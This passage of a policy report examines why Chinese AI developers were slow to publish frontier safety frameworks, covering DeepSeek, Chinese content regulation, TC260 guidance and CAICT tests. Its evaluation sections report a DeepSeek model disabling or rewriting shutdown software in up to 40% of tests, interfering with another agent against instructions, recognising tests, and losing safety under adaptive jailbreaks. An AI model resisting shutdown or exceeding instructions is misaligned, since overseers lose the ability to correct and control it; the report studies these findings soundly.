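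Outside China, signing the Seoul commitments was associated with publishing a framework. Twelve of the seventeen signatories there had published, while no non-signatory appeared in METR's comparison. This doesn't prove that the pledge caused the frameworks, since a company that already planned to write one would have found it easy to sign. In China the pledge had no visible effect. Z.ai and MiniMax had signed but not published, and the other six of the eight developers had neither signed nor published. Those six included DeepSeek, which eventually did publish.

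Three companies are too few to show that being Chinese made the difference. If chance alone had decided which eight of the twenty signatories failed to publish, all three Chinese companies would have been among the eight about 5% of the time (56 of the 1,140 possible trios). That probability is low largely because nine of the eleven American companies published. Among the nine signatories from outside the United States, six failed to publish, and chance would have put all three Chinese companies among those six about 24% of the time (20 of 84 trios). The figures are consistent with an explanation specific to Chinese companies, but they fit almost as well with the idea that companies outside the United States were under less pressure to publish.

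The companies also differed in how long they had before the deadline, which had nothing to do with nationality. Z.ai signed nine months before it, while MiniMax and 01.AI signed three days before. But signing late is a weak excuse for not having published ten months later, and Nvidia and Magic, which joined at the same time as MiniMax and 01.AI, are both among the twelve companies that published.

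The comparison is even weaker among the eight Chinese developers, because only two had signed. If either Z.ai or MiniMax published a framework, the rate for signatories would rise from zero to one half. The cases show only that a company can sign an explicit public promise to publish, answer detailed questions about its safety work, and still miss the deadline by more than a year. Reluctance to make promises therefore doesn't fully explain the absence of frameworks.

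### What DeepSeek disclosed before its policy

DeepSeek had promised less than Z.ai and did not answer the survey, but it published some details about safety on an undated web page explaining its training methods. DeepSeek says it filters hate speech, pornography, violence, spam and possible copyright infringements out of its training data. It says it then adds specially written safety examples at a later stage of training to bring the model into line with human values.

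In a short passage on misuse, DeepSeek lists concerns about privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination, and says that technology itself is neutral. The passage does not mention cyberattacks, biological or chemical weapons, or loss of human control. It says that the company has set up internal risk management systems, assesses the safety of its models and carries out red-team testing, but it gives no results or thresholds and does not say what the company would do if a model failed an assessment.

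DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1, the reasoning model it had released that January. The paper came with a safety evaluation of the model and a long supplement. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from Stanford CRFM, a university centre that studies large AI models, quotes DeepSeek's account of its training data. DeepSeek said it had trained the base version of its V3 model only on ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so V3 might have picked up knowledge from those models indirectly.

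This was a frank statement on a sensitive subject, and it is evidence that DeepSeek did not keep everything to itself. But the paper's safety evaluation has the same limit as a model card, and it was published eight months after the model's release.

The press report of DeepSeek's unpublished evaluation for frontier risks came out in the same month. If the unnamed sources were right, DeepSeek was willing to publish a safety evaluation in a scientific journal while keeping its tests for severe risks private. DIGITIMES cited experts who thought Chinese companies were discreet to avoid damaging market confidence while the authorities were watching for threats from AI. Sarah Sun, who runs the Singaporean nonprofit AI Governance Exchange, pointed out that American companies publish risk reports partly to help them raise money.

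Outsiders again had no substantial information about the biological, chemical and cyber risks of DeepSeek's next generation of models, V4, until late November 2026, when Concordia AI published an evaluation that DeepSeek had commissioned.

### Concordia AI's evaluation of V4 Pro 0813

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers cyberattacks, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The evaluators ran standard benchmarks and had testers attack the model. They tested the model with and without additional guardrails, and compared it with its predecessor V4 Pro 0424, Z.ai's GLM 5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. They also checked whether it had seen benchmark questions in training, and read the test logs for signs that it had recognised a test, refused to show what it could do, or cheated to reach an answer.

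DeepSeek paid for the work. Concordia AI says that the two sides agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome, and that DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. These are good terms for a commissioned study, although an evaluator may still want to be hired again. The findings are unflattering enough in places to be believable.

The main finding is that V4 Pro 0813's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest open-weight and proprietary models in all five areas. The details are more mixed:

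- **Cyberattacks.** The model can help users find and exploit vulnerabilities, which makes an attack easier for people with less skill. It cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.
- **Biological risks.** It beats human baselines on some biological benchmarks. It may make certain tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses easier, such as working out why a laboratory procedure has failed or interpreting DNA and protein sequences.
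- **Chemical risks.** It knows a lot of chemistry but is not the strongest of the tested models on advanced reasoning or hazardous compounds.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Its attempts at covert manipulation are easier to spot than its predecessor's. It has become much more likely to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, though it still does so less than the other models.
- **Loss of control.** It has limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act covertly over a long period.

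A model that makes laboratory troubleshooting easier does not necessarily cross a threshold such as OpenAI's "High" level for biological risk. DeepSeek had not published its own threshold when the evaluation appeared, so readers could not tell what the biological finding meant for the release of the weights.

A ranking below the strongest models is also only a relative measure. If the strongest models are dangerous, a slightly weaker one can be too, and a developer whose models improve as fast as the strongest ones will remain behind them even as its own become more capable. The comparison still matters for DeepSeek's later conduct, because the policy it published about a week later sorts models by how they compare with the strongest ones available.

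Concordia AI itself warns against treating lower capability as lower risk, and its tests of the safeguards show why. When attackers adapted their jailbreaks to the model's responses, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the area. Guardrails improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain on biological risks. The model was at least as safe as the comparable open-weight models in the study when the guardrails were on, but it broke safety rules much more often without them.

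The evaluators tested the model only through an API, so their results cover how it responds to prompts, including hostile ones, but not what someone could make of it by training the weights further. Even the figures without guardrails may therefore understate the risk from an open-weight model. OpenAI tried to estimate the effect of further training on its own open-weight model by fine-tuning it on biology and cyber tasks.

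Concordia AI urges caution about the figures for rewriting shutdown scripts (40% of relevant cases without guardrails, 12% with them), because the model often recognised that it was being tested, especially on the benchmarks for shutdown resistance and for misaligned behaviour by AI agents. It is hard to know whether this made the figures too low or too high. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, but it may also resist more freely because it treats the scenario as a puzzle with no real stakes.

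A month earlier, another Chinese group had found something similar in a different DeepSeek model. Fangcun AI, a Beijing organisation whose core members come from Tsinghua University, ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned that shutdown was imminent, the model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate dropped to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, it stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

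The similar 39% and 40% figures should not be treated as one result confirmed twice, because the groups tested different models and the lower figures have different causes. Fangcun's came from an instruction to the model, and Concordia AI's from external guardrails. The studies share a weakness, since Fangcun also reported that its model often seemed to know it was being evaluated. But they were funded separately. According to AsiaOne, DeepSeek gave Fangcun no money, free computing or special access, and the group used the public API available to any customer. That makes it harder to dismiss the shutdown behaviour as peculiar to Concordia AI's commissioned study.

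## How content regulation directs developers' safety work

Chinese law requires companies that offer generative AI to the public to show that their services avoid prohibited content, but it does not require them to publish a policy on severe risks. One explanation for the missing frameworks is that developers focused their safety work on what the law required. This explanation needs evidence that developers had no legal duty to publish a framework, and separate evidence that complying with content rules took the place of work on severe risks.

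The central rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which seven government bodies issued in July 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. Companies and research institutions that do not serve the domestic public are exempt, according to the encyclopedia entry *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

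### From safety assessment to approval

Providers must file a service with the authorities if it could shape public opinion or mobilise people, as Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) explains. In practice, this covers publicly available chatbots and image generators, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), which reviews developments in 2024.

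The developer assesses its own service and submits a report. It also gives the cyberspace regulators access to the model before release so that they can check its performance themselves. The provincial office and the national Cyberspace Administration of China must both approve the filing. Concordia AI compares the process to a licensing regime. In early 2026, filing took two months on average in Beijing, after officials there began guiding applicants individually, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026).

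*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, sets the figures for the assessment. It took effect on 1 November 2025. A developer must keep a bank of at least 2,000 questions to test what its model generates, and update it every month. The developer also needs two other banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. Assessors then draw samples from the training data and the question banks.

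| What assessors check | Minimum sample | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items for each type of data, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
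| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The last test stops a developer from passing with a model that avoids every sensitive subject. The topics the model should answer questions about include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs".

A service that misses a required result does not comply with that part of the standard. The usual remedy is more training, and the standard suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then test it again. Developers may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of its information is illegal or "unhealthy". The standard sets no penalties, but a developer whose filing fails at either level of government cannot complete the procedure.

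Regulators also act against products already on the market. By July 2026 a national campaign against the misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed over six million pieces of illegal information, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

The standard is formally a recommendation, although its introduction says it supports filing and testing. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubted whether regulators could enforce the stricter measures while Chinese companies competed so fiercely and updated their models so fast.

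The number of filed services has quadrupled in less than two years, from 302 at the end of 2024 to 1,245 on 31 October 2026. The latest count comes from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications had gone through a simpler local registration open to products that directly use a model already on file. At the end of 2025 there were 748 filed services and 435 registered applications, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026).

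An application that is already online must display the name of its model and the filing or registration number. The standard also requires providers to disclose a service's limitations, its suitable uses and a summary of the models and algorithms behind it. Users can learn from these disclosures that a chatbot has been filed or registered, but not how it scored or what result would have kept it off the market.

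### What the tests measure

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight are types of content that violate "socialist core values", including incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, and pornography. Nine are forms of discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as intellectual property infringement, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information.

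Prohibited and discriminatory content accounts for 17 of the 31 risks (55%) and a larger share of the testing. The main question bank must include at least 50 questions on each of those 17 risks but only 20 on each of the other 14, so about three quarters of the questions that the standard assigns to particular risks (850 of 1,130) concern such content.

All 31 risks are about content in a broad sense, because each describes something that might appear in training data or in a model's output. None is a dangerous capability, such as being able to plan a cyberattack or help a novice make a biological weapon. The standard's security requirements, which include checks for hidden backdoors and monitoring for malicious inputs, protect the model from attackers but do not measure what an attacker could do with it.

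The content tests may still catch some dangerous answers. Instructions for making a bomb would probably count as content that the law prohibits, and a model that gave them would score lower. But a model that is able to give the instructions and refuses would pass. Testers would need to use elicitation to find out what the model could do if someone got past the refusal.

The pass rates suit ordinary content better than severe risks. Suppose a developer includes the minimum of 50 questions on terrorism in a bank of 2,000. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 25 of them, and the model is allowed to fail 100 questions in total. It could give an unacceptable answer to every question on terrorism and still pass, provided it did well on the rest. The refusal test has the same problem, since a sample of 300 would contain about 12 questions on terrorism and the model is allowed to wrongly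 answer 15. An overall pass rate makes sense for offensive remarks, where the aim is to have fewer of them, but a single useful answer about a weapon may be enough to cause the harm.

An earlier version of the requirements, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), did mention severe risks. This technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee directed providers to pay close attention to long-term risks. They were to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on its possible use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. But the document's definition of a passing answer referred only to the same 31 risks, and the 2025 standard omits the passage on long-term risks. State bodies have since addressed these risks in non-binding frameworks and plans for future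 standards, but not in the test that a chatbot has to pass.

DeepSeek, Alibaba's cloud business, Baidu and MiniMax helped draft the 2025 standard, and Zhipu AI worked on the 2024 document. These developers were evidently willing to spend staff time on detailed public rules for testing models, at least when those rules determined whether they could launch a product.

### A chatbot and its downloadable weights

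The procedure can miss much of a model's use, as DeepSeek's R1 shows. DeepSeek released R1's weights on 20 January 2025 (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, *Beyond DeepSeek*, 2025). If a company released a model today both as a chatbot and as open weights, the company's duties would depend on how people used the model.

| How people use the model | Who has duties | What the procedure requires |
|---|---|---|
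| The developer's public chatbot in mainland China | The developer | Full assessment and filing, monitoring of what users type, a new internal assessment after important updates |
| Another company's public app that calls the filed model | The company running the app | Local registration and a notice naming the model |
| A public service that runs on a phone | The service's provider | Assessment and filing, with keyword checks, logs and security updates on the device |
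| An organisation's private copy for internal work | Nobody | Nothing, because there is no service to the public |
| A copy downloaded and used abroad | Nobody | Nothing, because there is no service in mainland China |

The filing requirement is less clear for a Chinese company that runs its own copy of a model for the public. The simpler registration is for products that call a filed model directly, "through an API or other means", so an unmodified copy may qualify. If the company has trained the weights further, the product no longer uses exactly the model that regulators approved, and a full filing seems more appropriate.

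Private copies are common. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies in China had integrated localised versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems. The measures do not apply to such a system if officials use it only for internal work.

Some of the content work carries over when a developer releases a model's weights. The standard applies the 90% pass rate to the model's original output, before any filtering, so a developer has to train the model itself to give acceptable answers. The standard also requires keyword filters and monitoring staff, but these protect only the hosted service.

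Publishing weights does not fit easily into the standard's definition of a service, which gives chat interfaces and programmable interfaces as examples. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*, Liao Huijiao and Zhang Taolüe, two legal scholars at Tongji University in Shanghai, argued that China lacks adequate ways to assess the risks of open-source models and track their spread. They did not yet consider regulation urgent, but warned that a jump in capabilities could quickly change this.

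### Changes in binding law

China had other binding rules on AI before the Interim Measures. Rules on recommendation algorithms date from March 2022, and rules on synthetic text, images, sound and video from January 2023. Both require companies to file algorithms that could influence public opinion, according to the law firm Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026).

China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, includes a new article on AI. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and infrastructure, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety supervision. It gives regulators a basis for further rules on severe risks, but it does not require developers to publish a safety policy.

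The rules on science and technology ethics review, in force on a trial basis since December 2023, come closer to regulating research itself. Organisations that carry out ethically sensitive AI research must set up a review committee. Outside experts must also conduct a second review of some projects, including work on models that can mobilise public opinion and on highly autonomous decision systems in settings with safety or health risks. Organisations record their committees and these projects on a government platform, but they have no duty to tell the public which results would stop a project.

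In April 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and four other departments issued rules on AI services that imitate human interaction, such as companion chatbots. Providers must define safety requirements for every stage of a service, from deployment to termination, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026). The rules, which took effect in July, concern how a service treats its users, so a model with dangerous knowledge of chemistry could still comply with them.

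Chinese regulators have also started to issue rules on AI agents. In May 2026, three government bodies issued policy opinions on agents, which they defined as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act by themselves. On 6 November, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearable devices that come with an agent installed. The notice covers the agent's permissions, network and data security, and how the agent carries out tasks, according to Xinhua's *工业和信息化部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026).

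Manufacturers must test how the agent works with the device before they can get a licence to connect it to the telephone network. They must also assess the risk of fraud. If a device changes significantly, the manufacturer must report this to the ministry and test it again, according to the financial newspaper National Business Daily's *工信部：加强智能体终端设备进网管理* (2026). These requirements are a real condition on release, but they apply to device makers, and the reports go to the ministry.

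Filing is likely to expand. According to *合理配置智能体应用中网络安全保护义务*, a Legal Daily commentary by the legal scholar 赵精武 (2026), a new national plan for digital development calls for better assessment and filing of agents, on-device models and humanlike services. The plan also proposes safety risk assessments for AI applications in important sectors.

A general AI law could go further, but China did not have one in the summer of 2026. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said it would speed up the drafting (IT Home, *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程*, 2026). Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed that such a law require developers to monitor and assess the "extreme safety risks" of their models, but their proposal has no legal force. None of the binding rules described here requires a developer to publish a frontier safety framework.

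### Whether the content rules explain the absence

The first claim, that Chinese developers had no legal duty to publish, is therefore well supported. But it explains less about why they didn't publish than it seems to, because American developers had no such duty either when they began publishing frameworks in 2023. California's Senate Bill 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. All twelve policies in METR's December 2025 comparison were published before the law took effect, so something other than a Californian legal duty led those companies to publish.

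The second claim, about effort, has some circumstantial support. The topics on DeepSeek's web page about its training methods are close to the standard's list, and Z.ai says its safety centre works on immediate product safety. Complying with the standard also takes steady work, since a developer has to update its keyword list of at least 10,000 terms every week and its question banks every month. But without the content tests, these companies might have spent the time making their models more capable rather than working on severe risks.

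The content rules also do not prevent anyone from publishing a safety framework. Shanghai AI Laboratory helped draft the 2024 content requirements and later published a detailed framework. Mistral lacked one even though it is based in France.

The filing procedure may even have made a framework easier to write. Developers who go through it already test models before release, use numerical pass marks, submit to an outside body that can refuse approval, and test again after major updates. A framework would also need tests for severe risks, which require specialists in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and a public statement of what the developer would do with the results. The tests are expensive, but the statement costs little, and Z.ai had still not published one after promising to at Seoul.

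Content regulation alone also does not easily explain the timing of DeepSeek's policy. The number of filed services was still rising quickly in autumn 2026, and regulators were extending their tests to new kinds of product. But DeepSeek published its policy in December, although none of these rules required it to.

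## Whom the Chinese state expects to manage severe AI risks

Chinese state bodies have written far more about severe AI risks than Chinese developers have. They draft standards, test models and publish risk frameworks, and they involve companies in much of this work. A second explanation for the missing frameworks is that developers saw severe risks as the state's responsibility. A company that published its own rules would gain little credit with regulators and might seem to be telling officials what the limits should be.

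How the state divides the work is well documented. What company managers thought about it is mostly guesswork.

### The division of labour

| Body | Link to the state | Work on severe risks | Part played by developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | Standards committee guided by the Cyberspace Administration of China | Writes the AI Safety Governance Framework and national standards | Help with drafting, follow the framework voluntarily |
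| China AI Safety and Development Association | Government backing, but unclear status | Speaks for China abroad and advises the government | Not among the founding members |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed research institute | Tests models and co-wrote a model framework | May adopt the framework |
| CAICT | Think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Runs a safety benchmark | Register models for testing |

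Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at China University of Political Science and Law, says Chinese regulation of frontier AI doesn't require regular red-teaming and depends mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and "timely reporting to the government". *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, an issue of political scientist Jeffrey Ding's newsletter ChinAI, summarizes Zhang's views this way. On this account, a developer that found a dangerous capability would tell officials, but nobody would expect it to have told the public beforehand what it was looking for.

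### TC260's governance framework

TC260, the committee that wrote the content requirements for chatbots, also writes the fullest official account of AI risk in China, the AI Safety Governance Framework. It has issued a new version every September since 2024. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that for version 3.0, released on 14 September 2026, the committee brought in the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies, a technical centre under the Cyberspace Administration, research institutes and companies. Alibaba and Huawei appear in the acknowledgements of version 2.0.

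Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the framework's first version as a "toolbox" of risks, principles and general countermeasures. Severe risks became much more prominent in version 2.0, which Sheehan and Singer (2025) analysed for the Carnegie Endowment in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might use AI systems to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and proposed that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of their training data. For loss of control, it suggested circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations.

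TC260 also warned that open-source models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. In response, it called only for better assessment of how flaws spread from one model to the next, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying. This advice would not help a company decide whether to release its model weights.

Version 2.0 also introduced five grades of risk, from low to "extremely serious". SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, explains in *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* that the grade depends on how intelligent a system is, what people use it for and how widely they use it. The same model could therefore receive a higher grade in a power station than in a writing assistant. This approach suits regulators of particular industries, whom TC260 wants to adapt the grades to their own fields, but it works less well for open-weight models,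 because a developer can't know all the uses of a model before releasing it. Frontier safety frameworks usually avoid this problem by setting thresholds for the model's capabilities.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI has begun to show signs of improving itself, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. It also describes a jump in the automation and scale of AI-aided cyberattacks. The framework includes safety guidelines for developing models and an appendix on managing the risks of agents. Its principles still make promoting innovation the first priority.

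All three versions are guidance, and their publication doesn't commit any company to anything. Developers can use them to see which risks to consider, but outsiders can't learn from them what DeepSeek or Alibaba would do after a bad test result.

### From guidance to standards

TC260's guidance matters mainly because standards tend to follow it. Four months after version 1.0, the committee published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards and rules much faster than the United States does with the voluntary risk framework from its standards agency.

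In March 2026 TC260 set up a separate working group on AI safety, WG9. Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs it, and its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre, a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state security-testing centre. Concordia AI reported that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. The group had 89 member organisations that spring, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, according to SESEC's *TC260 Standards Week 2026*.

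The committee's priorities for 2026 were more ordinary than Zhou's speech:

- classifying and grading the security of AI applications
- assessing how mature an organisation's AI security is
- services that imitate human interaction
- the safety of agents
- guardrails
- data security and personal information

Work on agents and guardrails may well reduce the risk of misuse or loss of control. But the list has no standard for testing whether a model can help someone make a weapon or for publishing a company's safety policy. By May the group was discussing 16 proposed national standards at a meeting with more than 350 participants, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

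Two of the proposed standards would be mandatory. One covers companion chatbots and similar services, and the group's leaders expected to publish it in April 2027. The other covers agents, with China Mobile leading the drafting. It would require human intervention in high-risk operations and a way to shut an agent down in an emergency. According to SESEC, some participants objected that the technology was too immature for binding rules and that nobody had clearly defined an agent. If the standard is adopted despite these objections, it will be a firmer rule on one aspect of control than anything in the domestic commitments. However, it would apply to finished agent applications, so a developer could still release the underlying model's weights without meeting it.

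### The China AI Safety and Development Association

Chinese developers have had no national AI safety institute to test their models. The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025 at the Paris summit, describes itself as China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, but it does not test models itself. Its main job is to represent China in international discussions and advise the government, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study based on dozens of interviews.

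The association is a network of existing institutions centred on Tsinghua University. Several of them, including CAICT, Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, run their own tests. Singer and colleagues argue that a network spared the government from choosing between rival institutes. The network also let China join the international discussion without imposing binding requirements that might slow its developers.

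Elmgren and colleagues wrote that in October 2025 the association had no dedicated staff, budget of its own or Chinese-language website, although an official of the state planning agency had confirmed that the government backed it. Its founding document calls for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could threaten humanity. The association had no means of setting such thresholds for a company or checking a model against them.

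### A model framework for developers to adopt

In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the closest Chinese equivalent to an American company's safety framework. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework is a template that developers can adopt.

It sorts models into three zones with two lines. The yellow line is an early warning that a model is becoming dangerous, and the red line marks a level of risk that the developer should not tolerate. Below the yellow line, in the green zone, a developer may release the model normally and keep monitoring it. In the yellow zone, the developer should strengthen its safeguards and control who can use the model. Beyond the red line, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both.

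This links test results to release decisions, which the domestic commitments do not do. The yellow zone is also useful because a developer with only one threshold has no agreed response as a model approaches it.

The laboratory and Concordia AI also applied the scheme to a range of Chinese and foreign models, and placed all of them in the green and yellow zones. They ran the tests with Inspect, software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Elmgren and colleagues called the work a significant step forward for China, where researchers had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception by AI. But they judged that such evaluations were still far less developed there than in Britain and the United States.

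A company that adopted this text would still have had to decide difficult questions, such as who could order a suspension and what evidence would count as crossing a line. But it would not have had to start from an American document, and it could hardly have been accused of defying the state. Zhou Bowen, whose laboratory co-wrote the framework, later chaired the official working group on AI safety standards. The text was available for more than sixteen months before DeepSeek released its policy, and no leading commercial developer is known to have published its own version in that time.

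### CAICT's tests of 15 models

CAICT, the think tank that drafted the domestic commitments, launched its AI safety benchmark in April 2024. CAICT works with the industry alliance to get companies to take part. In July 2025 it released results for 15 models from three companies: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen series and four from Zhipu's GLM series. The tests examined their safety and security as coding models.

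| CAICT's risk class | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

Eleven of the 15 models were in the two worst classes. ChinAI, which reviewed the results, noted that CAICT had anonymised most of them. The counts don't show who made the two high-risk models. Both could be DeepSeek's, in which case every DeepSeek model in the test did badly, or DeepSeek could have made the best model in the test.

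According to Concordia AI, CAICT's published results in 2025 covered only hallucinations and the security of coding models, a narrower range than its original benchmark. Naming the models would have helped people who write software with them, but would have revealed little about most severe risks. A test of coding models may be relevant to cyberattacks, but it is not relevant to biological weapons.

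CAICT named the developer in at least one case. It tested DeepSeek's R1 with the financial technology company Ant Group and found that 6% of the model's reasoning processes involved sensitive categories, which it called a new type of content security risk. CAICT also found that harmful output from a Chinese reasoning model rose by 200% under attacks designed to provoke it, but described the model only as domestic and released in 2025.

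Companies may submit models more readily when a bad result won't embarrass them. The arrangement could still improve safety if developers receive their own scores and fix the problems. But it gives them no practice in explaining a bad result to outsiders, and customers can't reward the company that did best.

CAICT broadened the benchmark in February 2026. Version 2.0 has a section on frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also has tests for particular industries and for agents. The first results of the year were for agents that run on phones and other devices. The agents rarely produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks.

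For the next round, CAICT invited companies to register models for tests in June and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The test categories, which included coding models, AI smartphones and automated security testing of agents, covered only part of the new benchmark. Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the full range of frontier risks. A company could therefore earn a government-backed safety certificate in 2026 without anyone having checked whether its model could help with biological weapons.

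### The dispute over "complete passivity"

The Future of Life Institute criticized leaving severe risks to the state. In its July 2026 index, it told Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, in identical words, to move beyond "passive deference to regulation". It considered deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" as a strategy for highly advanced AI. It also attributed the companies' grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to their own safety leadership.

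"Complete" is too strong, because developers help write the standards they later follow, and Z.ai reported some safety preparations of its own in the institute's survey. The criticism is fairer for the most severe risks, where official guidance is still general. A company that waits for a binding test of whether its model can help make a weapon may release several generations of models before such a test exists.

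Defenders of the Chinese approach can reply that a state can hold a company to a rule more firmly than the company can hold itself. Much of the evidence is that American developers have weakened their own pledges. Reviewers for the index complained that Anthropic and OpenAI had made their commitments depend partly on what competitors did. If a regulator imposes the same requirement on every company, none of them can use a rival's conduct as an excuse.

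Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, has made part of this case in Chinese. In an interview carried by 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen conceded that version 3.0 of TC260's framework was not mandatory, but said regulators can use it as a yardstick to measure companies. Companies therefore have reason to meet it before anyone asks. Wen added that those that follow it voluntarily will earn more trust from consumers. Wen did not compare the framework with American policies, so the interview supports only the first half of the reply, that official guidance can have force without being law.

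The reply is convincing for content, where regulators can keep a chatbot off the market. It may become convincing for agents if the mandatory standard takes effect. For biological weapons or loss of control of a frontier model, it is still a prediction. Zhang's point that the rules do not require regular red-teaming seriously weakens the claim that the state already binds developers more tightly than their own promises would.

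Chinese officials could supervise developers and still require them to publish their frameworks, as California does, so that both regulators and outsiders could hold developers to them. If companies report only to the government, the public has to trust that officials receive the reports and act on them.

### Official warnings and company motives

If developers stayed quiet for fear of raising risks that officials had not, that fear should have faded over time. TC260's 2024 chatbot requirements already mentioned AI that could copy itself or help make weapons. In September 2025, TC260 added a principle on preventing loss of control to its governance framework, as China Daily reported. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a later white paper appears to have been the first policy document issued directly by the central government to highlight the combined risks of AI and dual-use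 chemicals.

In July 2026, President Xi Jinping referred to loss of control in a speech at the World AI Conference. This was his first known mention of the risk specifically in connection with AI, according to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project. *Forum* also cautioned that it was unclear whether Chinese leaders were worried about AI pursuing the wrong goals, as foreign safety researchers are. Companies could use Xi's wording without resolving that question. In early September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

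State-linked bodies had also encouraged developers to study what frameworks contain. CAICT, for example, referred the signatories of the domestic commitments to American frameworks, and its January 2026 report said that industry urgently needed a systematic framework to guide its actions. A developer that took this advice and published the result would have been following a government think tank. The idea that companies feared acting before the state did is therefore weak for 2025 and weaker for 2026.

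The other half of the explanation, that a company had little to gain, is more convincing. Companies did not have to follow official encouragement, and one that ignored it could still file its chatbots, help draft standards and submit models for anonymous tests. More official guidance may have reduced the incentive to publish, since a company could point to TC260's framework when someone asked about severe risks. The explanation is hard to test because official warnings could either encourage companies to publish or persuade them that the state was already managing the risks.

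DeepSeek released its policy eleven weeks after version 3.0 of the governance framework, which fits the idea that the state's attention made publication safer or more useful. But version 2.0 had covered many of the same risks a year earlier and no similar release followed, so the timing is inconclusive. In October 2026 Concordia AI noted a new safety department at ByteDance, so developers may have been responding to the same concerns by reorganising internally.

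There is little direct evidence of developers' motives. No developer is known to have said that it withheld a framework out of deference to the state. Z.ai's answers to the Future of Life Institute give the clearest view of one company's thinking, but the evidence in them is mixed. Its policy of notifying a regulator fits Zhang's description of the system, but the company did not mention the government when it explained why it had not published its plan for controlling very advanced AI. Any fear of getting ahead of officials also did not stop Z.ai from becoming the first Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments.

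## How much foreign reputation and foreign law matter to Chinese developers

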